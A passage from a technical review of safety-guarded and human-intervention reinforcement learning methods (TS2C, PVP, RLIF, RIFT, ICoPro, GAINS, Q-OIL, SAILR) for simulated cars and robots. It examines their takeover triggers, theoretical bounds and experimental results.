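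In practice, nobody knows the true Q_teacher. TS2C estimates it during a warm-up period in which the teacher drives alone for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so that it reaches more states. Ten neural networks learn Q from the same data but start with different random weights. This gives the practical trigger two conditions, and the teacher takes over if either one holds:

mean[E Q_i(s, a_teacher) − E Q_i(s, a_learner)] > 1.2, or variance[E Q_i(s, a_learner)] > 2.5

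The mean and variance are taken across the ten networks. The second condition covers states unlike those in the warm-up, where the networks tend to disagree because they have little data. Without it, a confident but wrong estimate could let a dangerous action through. However, all ten networks learn from the same drives, so they may make the same mistakes.

A trigger based on uncertainty may also keep bringing in the teacher after the learner no longer needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found this with an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, on a short MetaDrive road with cones and a roadblock. ThriftyDAgger's trigger did not adapt as the learner improved. A learner trained with the paper's own method needed no help after 4,000 steps. In TS2C, the ten networks stop training when the warm-up ends, so the learner's later experience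 cannot reduce their disagreement. Xue and colleagues still report that takeovers became rare soon after the learner began to drive.

TS2C also discourages the learner from provoking takeovers. The target for the learner's own Q, with the next action a′ drawn from the mixed policy, is:

y = r − λ·g(s′) + γ·Q(s′, a′) − α·log π_mixed(a′|s′)

If an action leads to a state s′ in which the trigger fires, the learner loses λ, which Xue and colleagues set to 1. The last term encourages exploration by rewarding variety in the actions. Because a′ comes from the mixed policy, the learner's estimate of Q includes rescues by the teacher. Apart from the 1-point penalty, heading for a barrier can therefore look almost harmless when the teacher will steer away. Xue and colleagues found that this penalty was important to the results, and they note that its size may need adjusting in tasks with larger or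 smaller rewards.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.2 in the TS2C paper bounds the mismatch between the states that the mixed policy reaches in training and those that the learner reaches alone. Let d_π(s) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Then:

‖d_mixed − d_learner‖ ≤ βγ/(1 − γ) × E‖π_teacher − π_learner‖

The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences, taken over states on the left and over actions on the right, so each distance lies between 0 and 2. E averages over the states that the mixed policy visits. β is a takeover rate between 0 and 1, weighted toward states where the teacher and learner disagree more. β is 1 when the teacher always drives, as when it records data for behaviour cloning.

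Suppose the average disagreement is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. The bound for cloning is then 4.95, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 2. With β = 0.2, the bound falls to 0.99, which rules out any larger distance.

But β can be large even when takeovers are rare. If the two policies disagree by 1 in the 5% of steps where the teacher takes over and by 0.01 in the rest, β is 0.84 and the bound is again 4.95. This is plausible for TS2C, since Xue and colleagues chose thresholds that kept takeovers below 5% of steps.

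Theorem 3.4 concerns the return J that the car earns while the guard is active:

J(π_mixed) ≥ J(π_teacher) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ)

The mixed policy loses nothing relative to the teacher on steps the teacher controls, and at most the threshold ε on steps the learner controls, because a larger loss would trigger a takeover. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a takeover rate of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the mixed policy can therefore fall short of the teacher by at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.

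The appendix restates the theorem without the factor (1 − β), which makes the shortfall 10. This looser version is safer because the proof weights β by how much the policies disagree, but the argument holds only if β is the unweighted discounted share of steps the teacher controls. If 0.2 is that share, 8 is correct.

*UOPD* (2026) studies language-model agents in which a teacher replaces actions the learner is uncertain about. It gives a related theorem that links the improvement in return to the difference in value between each teacher action and the proposed action it replaced. A takeover therefore helps only to the extent that the teacher's action is better, however uncertain the learner was.

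For a trigger based on actions, Theorem 3.3 bounds the gap in both directions:

|J(π_mixed) − J(π_teacher)| ≤ √2 × (1 − β) × R_max × √(H − ε)/(1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. This trigger reverses EGPO's comparison and fires when the learner gives too little probability to the teacher's actions. With β = 0.2, R_max = 1 and a square-root term equal to 0.5, the bound is about 5,657. No return can exceed 100 at this discount factor, so the bound is too loose to be informative.

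The two thresholds are in different units, so the gap between 8 and 5,657 exaggerates the advantage of TS2C. A fairer comparison is how the bounds grow as later rewards count for more. If 1/(1 − γ) doubles, the value-based bound doubles while the action-based bound quadruples. Even the value-based bound was weak at the experiments' settings. With a threshold of 1.2 and takeovers in 5% of steps, it allows a shortfall of 114, more than the entire return of a car that earns 1 point per step.

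The published formula for Theorem 3.3 also contains two errors. In the preprint, the middle term is J(π_teacher), so the formula only compares the teacher's return with itself. The appendix and the conference version by Xue and colleagues have the correct term, J(π_mixed).

The sign of H is wrong as well. Entropy is minus the average log-probability, so the proof should give √(−H − ε). The paper also requires ε to be positive, but log-probabilities are never above zero when the set of actions is finite, so a positive threshold would make the teacher take over at every step. With H = 0.5 and ε = −2, the correct quantity under the root is 1.5 and the published one is 2.5. The published bound still holds in this case but is looser than necessary. With continuous actions, H can be negative, and the published bound can then be too tight.

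Because of the sign error, Xue and colleagues also conclude that a teacher with higher entropy allows a larger gap between its return and the mixed policy's, but the corrected formula gives a smaller gap. The error does not affect TS2C's value-based trigger, which has a separate proof.

Neither return bound covers the finished learner driving alone. Xue and colleagues limit the further difference in return between the mixed policy and the learner to β × R_max/(1 − γ)² times their average disagreement. With β = 0.2 and an average disagreement of 0.05, this limit is 100, which is the entire possible return, so the case for the finished learner depends on experiments.

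### Tests with good and bad teachers

Xue and colleagues also used MetaDrive, with 100 scenes for training and 50 held-out scenes for testing. They trained one driver with PPO, a standard algorithm, and saved it at different stages to get teachers of high, medium and low ability. They ran each method with four random seeds. They compared TS2C with EGPO and with Importance Advising, in which the teacher takes over when its Q estimates differ widely between actions, a sign that the choice matters.

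TS2C reached about the same performance with all three teachers within 200,000 steps, and its learners outperformed the medium and low teachers. EGPO and Importance Advising stayed close to the level of those two teachers and had higher training costs than TS2C. With the medium teacher, TS2C earned more reward and crashed less during training than SAC and PPO, which had no teacher.

The most informative test replaced TS2C's trigger with an action-based one and changed nothing else. Performance dropped sharply, so TS2C's gains over EGPO probably come from its trigger rather than from other differences between the methods. TS2C also outperformed teachers trained by PPO, SAC and behaviour cloning, which suggests that the result does not depend on how the teacher was trained.

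EGPO, the older method, can still be the better choice. Xue and colleagues tested both methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on balancing a pendulum and on two tasks with simulated legs, Hopper and Walker. TS2C outperformed plain SAC on all three tasks, but EGPO did best on the pendulum. The researchers explain that the pendulum has only one control and that the teacher's action was already close to the best one, so staying near the teacher did little harm. EGPO struggled in Hopper and Walker, where the best action was further from the teacher's.

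TS2C's low training cost may leave out crashes during its warm-up, when the teacher drives for 50,000 steps with noise added to its actions before the learner takes its first step. Xue and colleagues don't say whether these crashes are counted. The warm-up is a quarter as long as the 200,000 steps within which TS2C converged, and if a weak teacher crashed once every 500 steps, it would cause 100 crashes. EGPO needs no warm-up to build its trigger because it takes the probabilities directly from the teacher's policy, so leaving out the warm-up would make TS2C look safer than it is compared with EGPO.

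### When the reward is wrong, so is the guard

Xue and colleagues say that TS2C has a substantial safety guarantee "without being affected by the teacher's own performance". Their own result on training cost, Corollary 3.5, does not support this. It applies to a version of the trigger that subtracts a penalty w for each unit of harm from the reward. If C is the expected harm, with later harm discounted, then:

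C(π_mixed) ≤ C(π_teacher) + (1 − β)ε/(w(1 − γ)) + [J(π_mixed) − J(π_teacher)]/w

The bound starts from the harm the teacher would do alone, so a reckless teacher weakens it. As a remedy for driving, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes adding a physics-based model that sets a minimum level of performance when the human teacher's guidance is poor. Safety then depends on the physics model as well.

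The last term in the bound is more troubling because it allows more harm as the mixed policy earns more than the teacher. Suppose each crash deducts 10 points, the teacher alone would cause 1 crash, and the threshold term adds 0.8. If the mixed policy earns 30 points more than the teacher, the bound is 4.8 crashes. If a flaw in the reward lets it earn 80 points more, the bound rises to 9.8. The extra crashes at least come with better driving if the reward is accurate, but if it is wrong, the learner may gain nothing of value.

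(One line of the appendix adds the harm to the reward instead of subtracting it. The corollary follows only with the minus sign used in the main text.)

The bound allows these crashes without predicting them. They are possible because the trigger depends only on whether the learner's action will lower the expected reward. In Road Runner, where the bird could earn extra points by dying, a value-based guard trained on the score would leave the learner in control. EGPO's trigger uses no reward, so it would block the move if its teacher never died on purpose. Peng and colleagues trained an EGPO learner with the environment reward set to zero, and it still succeeded in 79% of tests.

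As written, TS2C offers even less protection than the corollary assumes. Its ten networks learn from the ordinary reward, and the published settings include no value for the weight w. MetaDrive rewards speed, distance and arrival, and counts crashes separately as cost. A scrape that barely slows the car would therefore reduce its reward only slightly and might not fire the trigger. A serious crash would usually fire it, because the car would lose most of its future reward. This may explain why training cost was still low in the experiments.

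Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work without access to the environment reward. They suggest using proxy rewards from unsupervised skill discovery, which lets an agent learn varied behaviours without a task reward. But these rewards are not guaranteed to measure harm, so they would not solve the safety problem.

### Giving the trigger its own measure of danger

One way to separate the guard from the reward is to trigger takeovers with a cost that measures danger directly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, did this for lane changes on a simulated motorway. Their cost depends on how closely the car follows or leads other vehicles:

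c = max(0, 1 − distance/(1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 metres a second, the safe distance is 24 metres. A gap of 12 metres at that speed gives a cost of 0.5, regardless of the car's reward. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode.

The teacher had trained on a simpler road, where it earned reward only for moving, and was far from ideal for the new task. In medium traffic, it crashed in 1% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.37. The finished learner had the same crash rate but earned 47.34, so the imperfect teacher did not prevent it from improving. In the same traffic, an EGPO learner earned 44.55 and crashed in 3% of episodes. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with TS2C, so it's unclear which trigger would protect better with the same teacher and task.

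The method also lowers the value the learner assigns to actions that are unlikely under the teacher's policy. This penalty grows when the learner exceeds its safety limit and shrinks as it becomes safer. The learner also gives less weight to takeover data in which the teacher's action is very unlikely under the learner's policy. Removing either feature made the learner somewhat worse, so the results do not come from the trigger alone.

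All the methods crashed more often when the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The learner crashed in 9% of episodes and EGPO in 11%, so the learner kept its lead of two percentage points. Its crash rate is still too high for it to drive alone.

The trigger responds to the cost of the previous step, so it fires when the car is already too close. The learner also gets no practice at recovering, because the teacher keeps control until the episode ends. Huang and colleagues accept that finer control over recovery might help, and plan to add more of the risks from vehicles alongside.

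The threshold itself moves during training. After each epoch of 4,000 steps it changes by:

0.5 × (0.05 − recent takeover rate)

The guard therefore becomes more permissive when takeovers are rare and stricter when they are common. This gives a safe learner more freedom, but a higher threshold also makes takeovers rarer, which raises the threshold again. Without takeovers, the threshold rises by 0.025 per epoch, so after 40 epochs it would have risen by 1, the largest value the cost can take, and the trigger could no longer fire. A fixed maximum is meant to limit this rise, so the guard's protection late in training depends on where the designers set that maximum.

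Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on the return, without the sign error in Theorem 3.3. They replace the entropy term with −log δ, where δ is the lowest probability the learner gives to any of its five actions. Even in the best case, when all five are equally likely, the bound exceeds 14,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a takeover rate of 0.2. The return still cannot exceed 100, so this bound also guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it ensures safety.

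## Learning from human takeovers when no reward can be trusted

A trigger that measures lost reward, like the one in TS2C, fails when the reward is wrong. A person at the controls can notice trouble without a reward, and their takeovers can also train the learner. Each takeover identifies an action the person would not accept and shows what they did instead. Some methods learn only from these takeovers, so a flaw in the reward cannot mislead them. But these methods depend on the person, who may react late or take over needlessly. A person who takes over only to prevent crashes also gives the learner little information about its goal.

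### Turning takeovers into values

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou published in 2022, trained a simulated car using human takeovers. It ignores the environment's reward and estimates a substitute for Q, which it raises for the person's actions and lowers for the actions they overrode. It also discourages behaviour that leads to takeovers.

The same three researchers and two others then developed a simpler method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the substitute Q fixed targets. A person watches the learner drive and holds down a button to take over. During the takeover the person's action a_h moves the car, but the system also records the action a_n that the learner would have taken. It then trains Q to make this loss as small as possible:

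(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

The target is therefore +1 for the demonstrated action and −1 for the overridden action. The learner always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Takeovers cover only some of the states the car visits. PVP fills in the rest with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of one step towards the value of the best action at the next. Without a reward, the loss for this part is:

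(Q(s, a) − γ·max Q(s′, a′))²

This loss applies to every recorded step, whoever was driving.

Suppose a van has parked in the car's lane, and γ is 0.9. State 1 is the open road, state 2 is further along beside a lay-by, state 3 is right behind the van, and state 4 is the lay-by. The learner drives from state 1 to state 3 without a takeover. Its next action would have been to drive on, but the person takes over and steers round the van. On another attempt, the learner turns into the lay-by and stays there. The person is watching only for collisions, so they don't take over.

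| State | Action | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, behind the van | Steer round it | The person did this | +1 |
| 3, behind the van | Drive on | The person overrode this | −1 |
| 2, beside the lay-by | Drive on to state 3 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| 1, open road | Drive on to state 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4, in the lay-by | Stay | 0.9 × its own value | 0 |
| 2, beside the lay-by | Turn into the lay-by | 0.9 × 0 | 0 |

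Staying in the lay-by leads back to the lay-by, so its value has to equal 0.9 times itself, which is true only of zero. The learner will now drive on from states 1 and 2 and steer round the van in state 3, although the person intervened in only one of these states. (The temporal-difference loss also pulls the labelled +1 down a little, which the example leaves out.)

The −1 does not spread backwards, because the update uses only the value of the best action in state 3. The update can therefore credit the wrong behaviour. If the car reached the van much too fast, the fast approach would still have a value of 0.9 unless the person had overridden that too.

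Peng and colleagues tried a more obvious design, which gives the learner a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for its own overridden ones, but the policy learned nothing, however much the person intervened. The −1 rewards can't be used because the update needs the state that follows each action, and the car never carries out an overridden action. That leaves only the +1 rewards, which the learner can collect by misbehaving until the person takes over.

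### Five people teaching cars to drive

Five college students with driving licences and video game experience took part in the PVP experiments. Each first completed at least ten successful practice runs in every environment. The main test used MetaDrive, with 50 scenes for training and 50 new ones for testing. Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HACO and with two methods that imitate the person's corrections, HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). They also trained two ordinary learners, SAC and TD3, on the environment's reward.

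| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Crashes in training | Success in new scenes | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |

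PVP needed the least human driving of the four takeover methods and succeeded most often. Its advantage over the other three is hard to measure exactly because the paper gives no spread for their results, which suggests each was run only once. The figures also come from the best saved version of each policy, which makes all four methods look better.

PVP crashed less in total than TD3 because it learned in far fewer steps, so the totals overstate how safe human supervision was. PVP caused 77 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 per thousand, while TD3 averaged 1.7 per thousand over its much longer training. The finished PVP driver also crashed more often per test episode than SAC or TD3, despite its high success rate. People driving alone arrived in 97% of episodes and averaged 0.39 crashes per episode.

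In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP reached a 73% success rate after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control. IWR reached 60% and HACO 40%, while TD3 never reached the destination, even after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a PVP learner learned the driving task in 16 minutes, with a person in control for 1,200 steps.

Removing temporal-difference learning from PVP cut its success rate in MetaDrive from 86% to 22%. PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, so that brief but important corrections aren't lost among thousands of ordinary steps. Without this balance, its success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. It fell to 20% when the learner chose its actions partly at random. Participants said this car swayed constantly, which made it hard to react when it suddenly headed for the roadside.

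Adding the environment's reward back lowered the learner's rate of reaching its destination to 76% in MetaDrive and 47% in CARLA, perhaps because the reward did not match what people wanted. In MetaDrive, however, the learner with the reward crashed only 30 times in training, and it crashed slightly less often in tests than the version without the reward. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that an imperfect reward may still contain useful information about safety.

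### The lander that never lands

In RLIF, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, the learner receives −1 for the step that prompts a takeover and 0 for every other step. It doesn't have to imitate the person's corrections, so it can outperform the person at the task. HIRL also penalised overridden actions in Atari games, but its learner received the game's score as well.

Because takeovers are its only signal, an RLIF learner may avoid them without doing the task. In the van example, the learner loses 1 point for driving into the van. It loses nothing for steering round the van or for waiting in the lay-by forever, so it has no reason to continue its journey.

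*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this failure in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A simulated supervisor stopped the attempt if the craft descended too fast near the ground, and the RLIF learner avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground altogether.

They explain the problem with the *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action:

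d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

If φ(s, a) is the probability that the person takes over after action a in state s, and d is a policy's occupancy measure, then the policy's takeover rate is the sum of d(s, a)·φ(s, a) over all state-action pairs. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the takeover rate is linear in d, the policies with the lowest rate correspond to one face of the polytope.

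The size of the face depends on when the person takes over. If they take over whenever the learner departs from the one best action, the face is a single point, and avoiding takeovers means doing the task perfectly. If they block only one bad action in one state, the face is large and includes many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing a policy from such a face can suit every task, because whichever policy the rule selects, another policy on the face would be better under some true reward.

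The learner therefore needs more information, and their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes it from a base policy π₀. RIFT maximises the discounted sum of:

−φ(s, a) − ω·KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

When ω is small, RIFT puts avoiding takeovers first, then uses similarity to the base policy to choose among the remaining policies. Suppose the base policy drives past the lay-by 99% of the time. In that state, a learner that always turns in has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the base policy, compared with 0.01 for one that always drives past, so RIFT selects driving past.

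RIFT learned to land the spacecraft. It also did better than RLIF at two simulated walking and running tasks, especially when takeovers revealed little about the task and the base policy was good. The theory guarantees only that, at the optimum, RIFT has no more takeovers than its base policy. Fewer takeovers need not mean better performance, which was the original problem. In one test, the base policy had learned only to avoid takeovers and succeeded in almost half its attempts. RIFT barely changed that success rate, because the base policy contained no further information about the task.

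All of these supervisors were programs, and most intervened when an action's value fell too far below that of the best action. *Q-OIL* casts doubt on such tests. It compared six learning methods on two simulated robot tasks, first with four human supervisors and then with simulated ones. The methods ranked in the same order as with people when the simulated supervisors reacted to stalled progress, but not when they reacted to the quality of single actions. RIFT's lead over RLIF may therefore change when real people supervise.

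PVP instead learns from what the person did as well as from the fact that they intervened. In the van example, it assigns a value of 0.9 to driving on and 0 to the lay-by, so the learner heads for the place where the person gave a demonstration. Peng and colleagues also told their participants to intervene whenever they would have driven differently, even if there was no danger. The learner gets much more information about the task this way, but the person has to put in more effort and the learner is tied to their habits. If a supervisor steps in only before a crash, the learner is freer to improve on their driving but learns little about where to go.

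### Adding back a reward that may be wrong

The learner could also receive a flawed reward alongside human corrections, so that each might make up for the other's errors. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* with a method called ICoPro, which repeats three phases.

First, the learner acts alone, and a person reviews short recordings of what it did. In each recording the person may replace one action with a better one, or leave everything as it is. Next, the learner trains on all the corrections so far until it agrees with 98% of them. The loss for a corrected action a_L is:

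max[Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

The maximum is over all actions a. The margin is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the correction is to brake, and Q is 0.50 for braking and 0.52 for accelerating. The loss is then 0.52 + 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.07, and it reaches zero once the Q for braking is at least 0.05 higher than for any other action. PVP fixes the values at +1 and −1, whereas this loss only ranks the corrected action above the others, so Q can still reflect the size of the rewards.

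In the last phase, the learner trains on the proxy reward while the margin loss keeps it close to the corrections. For states nobody has reviewed, it also uses the actions an earlier copy of its network would choose as extra labels. This keeps the policy stable and reduces the number of corrections a person has to make.

ICoPro does not protect the learner during training, because a person corrects its actions only after it has taken them. If a car hits a barrier, for example, the person marks the mistake after the crash.

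Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games with simulated labellers that corrected at most 1% of the steps. The scores below come from the larger of two labelling budgets, and the corrections-only column gives the better of two methods.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
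| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |

Combining the two signals helped in three of these games, and in Seaquest the learner outscored its labeller. In Alien, the learner did no better than a clone of the corrections. But these games are a weak test of whether corrections can fix a bad reward. The labellers had trained on the same proxy reward as the learner, so the two signals were unlikely to conflict.

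Simulated motorway driving was a fairer test, since most of the proxy rewards there differed from the one used to train the labeller. Some encouraged speed and others only penalised crashes. ICoPro came close to the labeller's performance with every proxy reward, while learning from the proxy reward alone was unstable and often produced poor driving.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ICoPro with worse corrections. It performed well when up to a quarter of them were random, and much better than the labeller when half were. Consistently weak labellers caused more trouble, because more corrections from them tended to lower the learner's score. The reward can average out random mistakes, but a mistake the labeller repeats keeps pushing the learner in the same wrong direction. The method also relies on the reward and the labeller being wrong in different situations, and the researchers leave the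 question of when that is enough to future work.

A small trial used 500 corrections from real people. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent trained only to imitate the same corrections. On the motorway, with a reward that only penalised crashes, ICoPro crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for the imitator. ICoPro made much better use of the corrections, but its crash rate is still dangerous.

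### People who take over too late or too early

PVP's appendix includes a bound that separates the ways a supervisor can fail. The expected number of unacceptable actions during training, with later ones discounted, is at most:

(κ + ε·ψ)/(1 − γ)

κ is the share of steps in which the learner does something unacceptable and the person fails to take over. ε is the person's own error rate at the controls, and ψ is the share of steps they control. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and PVP's takeover rate of 0.37, the bound is 0.47. If the person tires and κ rises to 0.01, it becomes 1.37.

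Too much caution can also make matters worse. A nervous supervisor who controls 90% of the steps might miss nothing, making κ zero, but the bound would still be 0.9 because their own errors count more often. In PVP, each needless takeover also gives a harmless action a target of −1. Peng and colleagues assume that the person stays attentive and always demonstrates desirable actions.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their takeovers. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of each operator's takeovers shifted by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's shifted by more than 3.3 seconds. If a robot acts ten times a second, a takeover 3.3 seconds late puts RLIF's penalty 33 steps after the mistake. In tests by Pronovost and colleagues,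 such delays hurt RLIF's performance but had little effect on RIFT, which could also rely on its base policy.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, gives the learner −1 for the step before a takeover, as in RLIF, and +10 for completing the task. It doesn't try to identify which takeovers came late. Because the same action may lead to a takeover on one occasion and not on another, GAINS estimates the whole range of returns that could follow an action instead of only their average. During training, it discards the highest estimates. To act, it samples several candidate actions and picks the one with the best lower range of returns.

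Suppose one action returns 10 or −1 with equal probability and another always returns 4. The gamble averages 4.5, so an ordinary learner would choose it. If GAINS averages only the lowest 70% of outcomes, the gamble is worth about 2.1 and the reliable action is still worth 4, so it chooses the reliable one. This caution is useful when variable returns indicate danger, but it may also make the learner avoid a good action that makes the supervisor nervous.

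The researchers compared GAINS with RLIF and other methods on four simulated robot tasks, in which people decided when to take over and trained policies supplied the corrections. GAINS led most clearly at arranging boxes and straightening a rope. It succeeded in 94% of attempts at arranging boxes, which the paper describes as a 44% improvement over RLIF. A method that imitates good actions did about as well as GAINS at picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, probably because the corrections on those tasks were reliable.

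Two details weaken the case that GAINS performs better because it handles inconsistent timing. In the box and rope tasks, the corrections came from a policy trained with GAINS, so they may have suited that method. The largest measured drop in success on the box task, 30.7%, also had little to do with timing. It occurred when the researchers restored a standard loss that limits how strongly the rare +10 reward affects learning. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4%, though it also added 28 safety violations on average over training.

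On physical robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug, succeeding more than 90% of the time after 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the operator couldn't see the socket well and took over late or at the wrong moment, which is the situation GAINS was designed for.

### Trying a correction without having to copy it

The corrections may also be poor. In *Q-OIL*'s eight-person study, 30.1% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. People also sometimes used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A learner that copies every correction may mix two strategies that don't work together.

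Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as something worth trying. It adds a small bonus b to each step that the person controls, on top of a reward for completing the task. This looks like the scheme that failed in the PVP experiments, where rewarding the person's steps gave the learner a reason to provoke takeovers. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of Q:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

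Q_optimistic(s, a) → r + b + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

The arrows show the target for each estimate, and b is zero when the learner is in control. The policy follows the optimistic estimate, so it is more likely to choose actions like the person's in the states where they took over. But the value of the next state always comes from the task estimate, which contains no bonus. In the van example, steering round the van would earn the bonus, but the approach that made the takeover necessary would not. The policy also weakly imitates the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps have a bonus, and the task reward increasingly determines what the learner does.

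Keeping the two estimates separate was necessary. With a single estimate, success in simulation fell as the bonus grew, because the bonus spread back to the mistakes that came before each takeover. With two estimates, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

Q-OIL also outperformed the other methods when four people supervised simulated robots, while RLIF failed to learn in the time available. One person then supervised a physical robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

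The hardest tests used a two-armed robot whose starting policy had already learned from large amounts of data and 25 demonstrations of the task. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning and imitation of the corrections. Q-OIL poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the other method in none, although a person had controlled less of Q-OIL's training (18.1% of steps, compared with 25.2%).

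## Robots that hand control to a recovery policy near failure

The moment when people take over often varies by a third of a second or more, and a walking robot can lose its balance in less time. Engineers can instead hand control to a recovery policy, a second program that steers the robot back to a stable posture. Fatigue doesn't affect the program, but someone has to decide when it should act, and it may itself make the robot fall.

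### Comparing the learner with its fallback

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proposed SAILR, a method that allows an action only if it is at most slightly more dangerous than what the fallback policy would do. The fallback policy has to be safe from the robot's usual starting position, but it can be useless at the task, so standing still might be enough.

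Let D(s, a) be the probability of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and the fallback policy acts from then on. D(s) is the probability if the fallback policy also chooses the current action. Both discount later failures, so a failure t steps away counts as γ^t. The extra danger of an action is:

A(s, a) = D(s, a) − D(s)

The fallback policy takes over if A exceeds a threshold η. TS2C, the driving method with a value-based trigger, makes a similar comparison using expected reward, so a wrong reward can make that comparison wrong. SAILR requires only a definition of failure, such as the robot falling over.

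The safety guarantee comes from adding up the extra danger over a whole run. Let c_t be 1 at the step when the robot fails and 0 at every other step. If the guarded robot passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, consider this sum:

Σ γ^t × [c_t + γ·D(s_{t+1}) − D(s_t)]

Most of the D terms cancel, because step 0 adds γ·D(s_1) and step 1 subtracts it again. This leaves Σ γ^t·c_t − D(s_0), which on average is the guarded robot's probability of failure minus the fallback policy's. Each bracket also has a meaning of its own. On average, c_t + γ·D(s_{t+1}) equals D(s_t, a_t), the danger of taking action a_t and then following the fallback policy, so the bracket equals A(s_t, a_t). Therefore:

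P_fail(guarded) = P_fail(fallback) + Σ γ^t × E[A(s_t, a_t)]

This is the *performance difference lemma*. When the learner's action goes through, A is at most η. When the fallback policy acts, A is zero on average. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives:

P_fail(guarded) ≤ P_fail(fallback) + η/(1 − γ)

With η = 0, the guarded robot is no more likely to fail than the fallback policy acting alone, however badly the learner behaves. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.001 allows an extra failure probability of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.01 allows an extra 1, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. Errors in D also weaken the bound. If the estimate could be wrong by 0.0005 in any state, the bound rises by about 0.1. A neural network is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere, so in practice the method's safety still has to be tested.

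### Making the guard unnecessary

SAILR also trains the learner to be safe without the guard. When the guard blocks an action, the fallback policy takes control of the robot, but the learner's recording ends with the blocked action and a reward of −1. The learner therefore loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. HIRL also penalised blocked actions in Atari games, but the game continued and the learner could still collect points.

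The best policy for this modified task never triggers the guard. In every state, at least one action is no more dangerous than the one the fallback policy would take, so the learner always has a permitted choice. If the learner never triggers the guard, removing it doesn't change the learner's behavior, so the safety guarantee still holds.

A real learner only comes close to the best policy. If its return in the modified task is ε below the maximum, the bound on its failure probability without the guard rises by ε. For example, if the learner can earn up to 1 point per step, its total return can reach 100 with γ = 0.99. Falling just half a point short may then add 0.5 to its failure probability. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would reduce this to 0.05.

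The guard can also prevent the learner from finding the best policy for the original task. If that policy would trigger the guard with probability 0.1, the bound allows the finished learner to earn about 10 fewer points out of 100. A larger penalty increases this possible loss.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated half-cheetah, a flat two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. One part of its body had to stay within a range of heights. SAILR led to far fewer violations of this limit during training than constrained reinforcement learning, and its final policies performed about as well as those trained with CPO, one such method.

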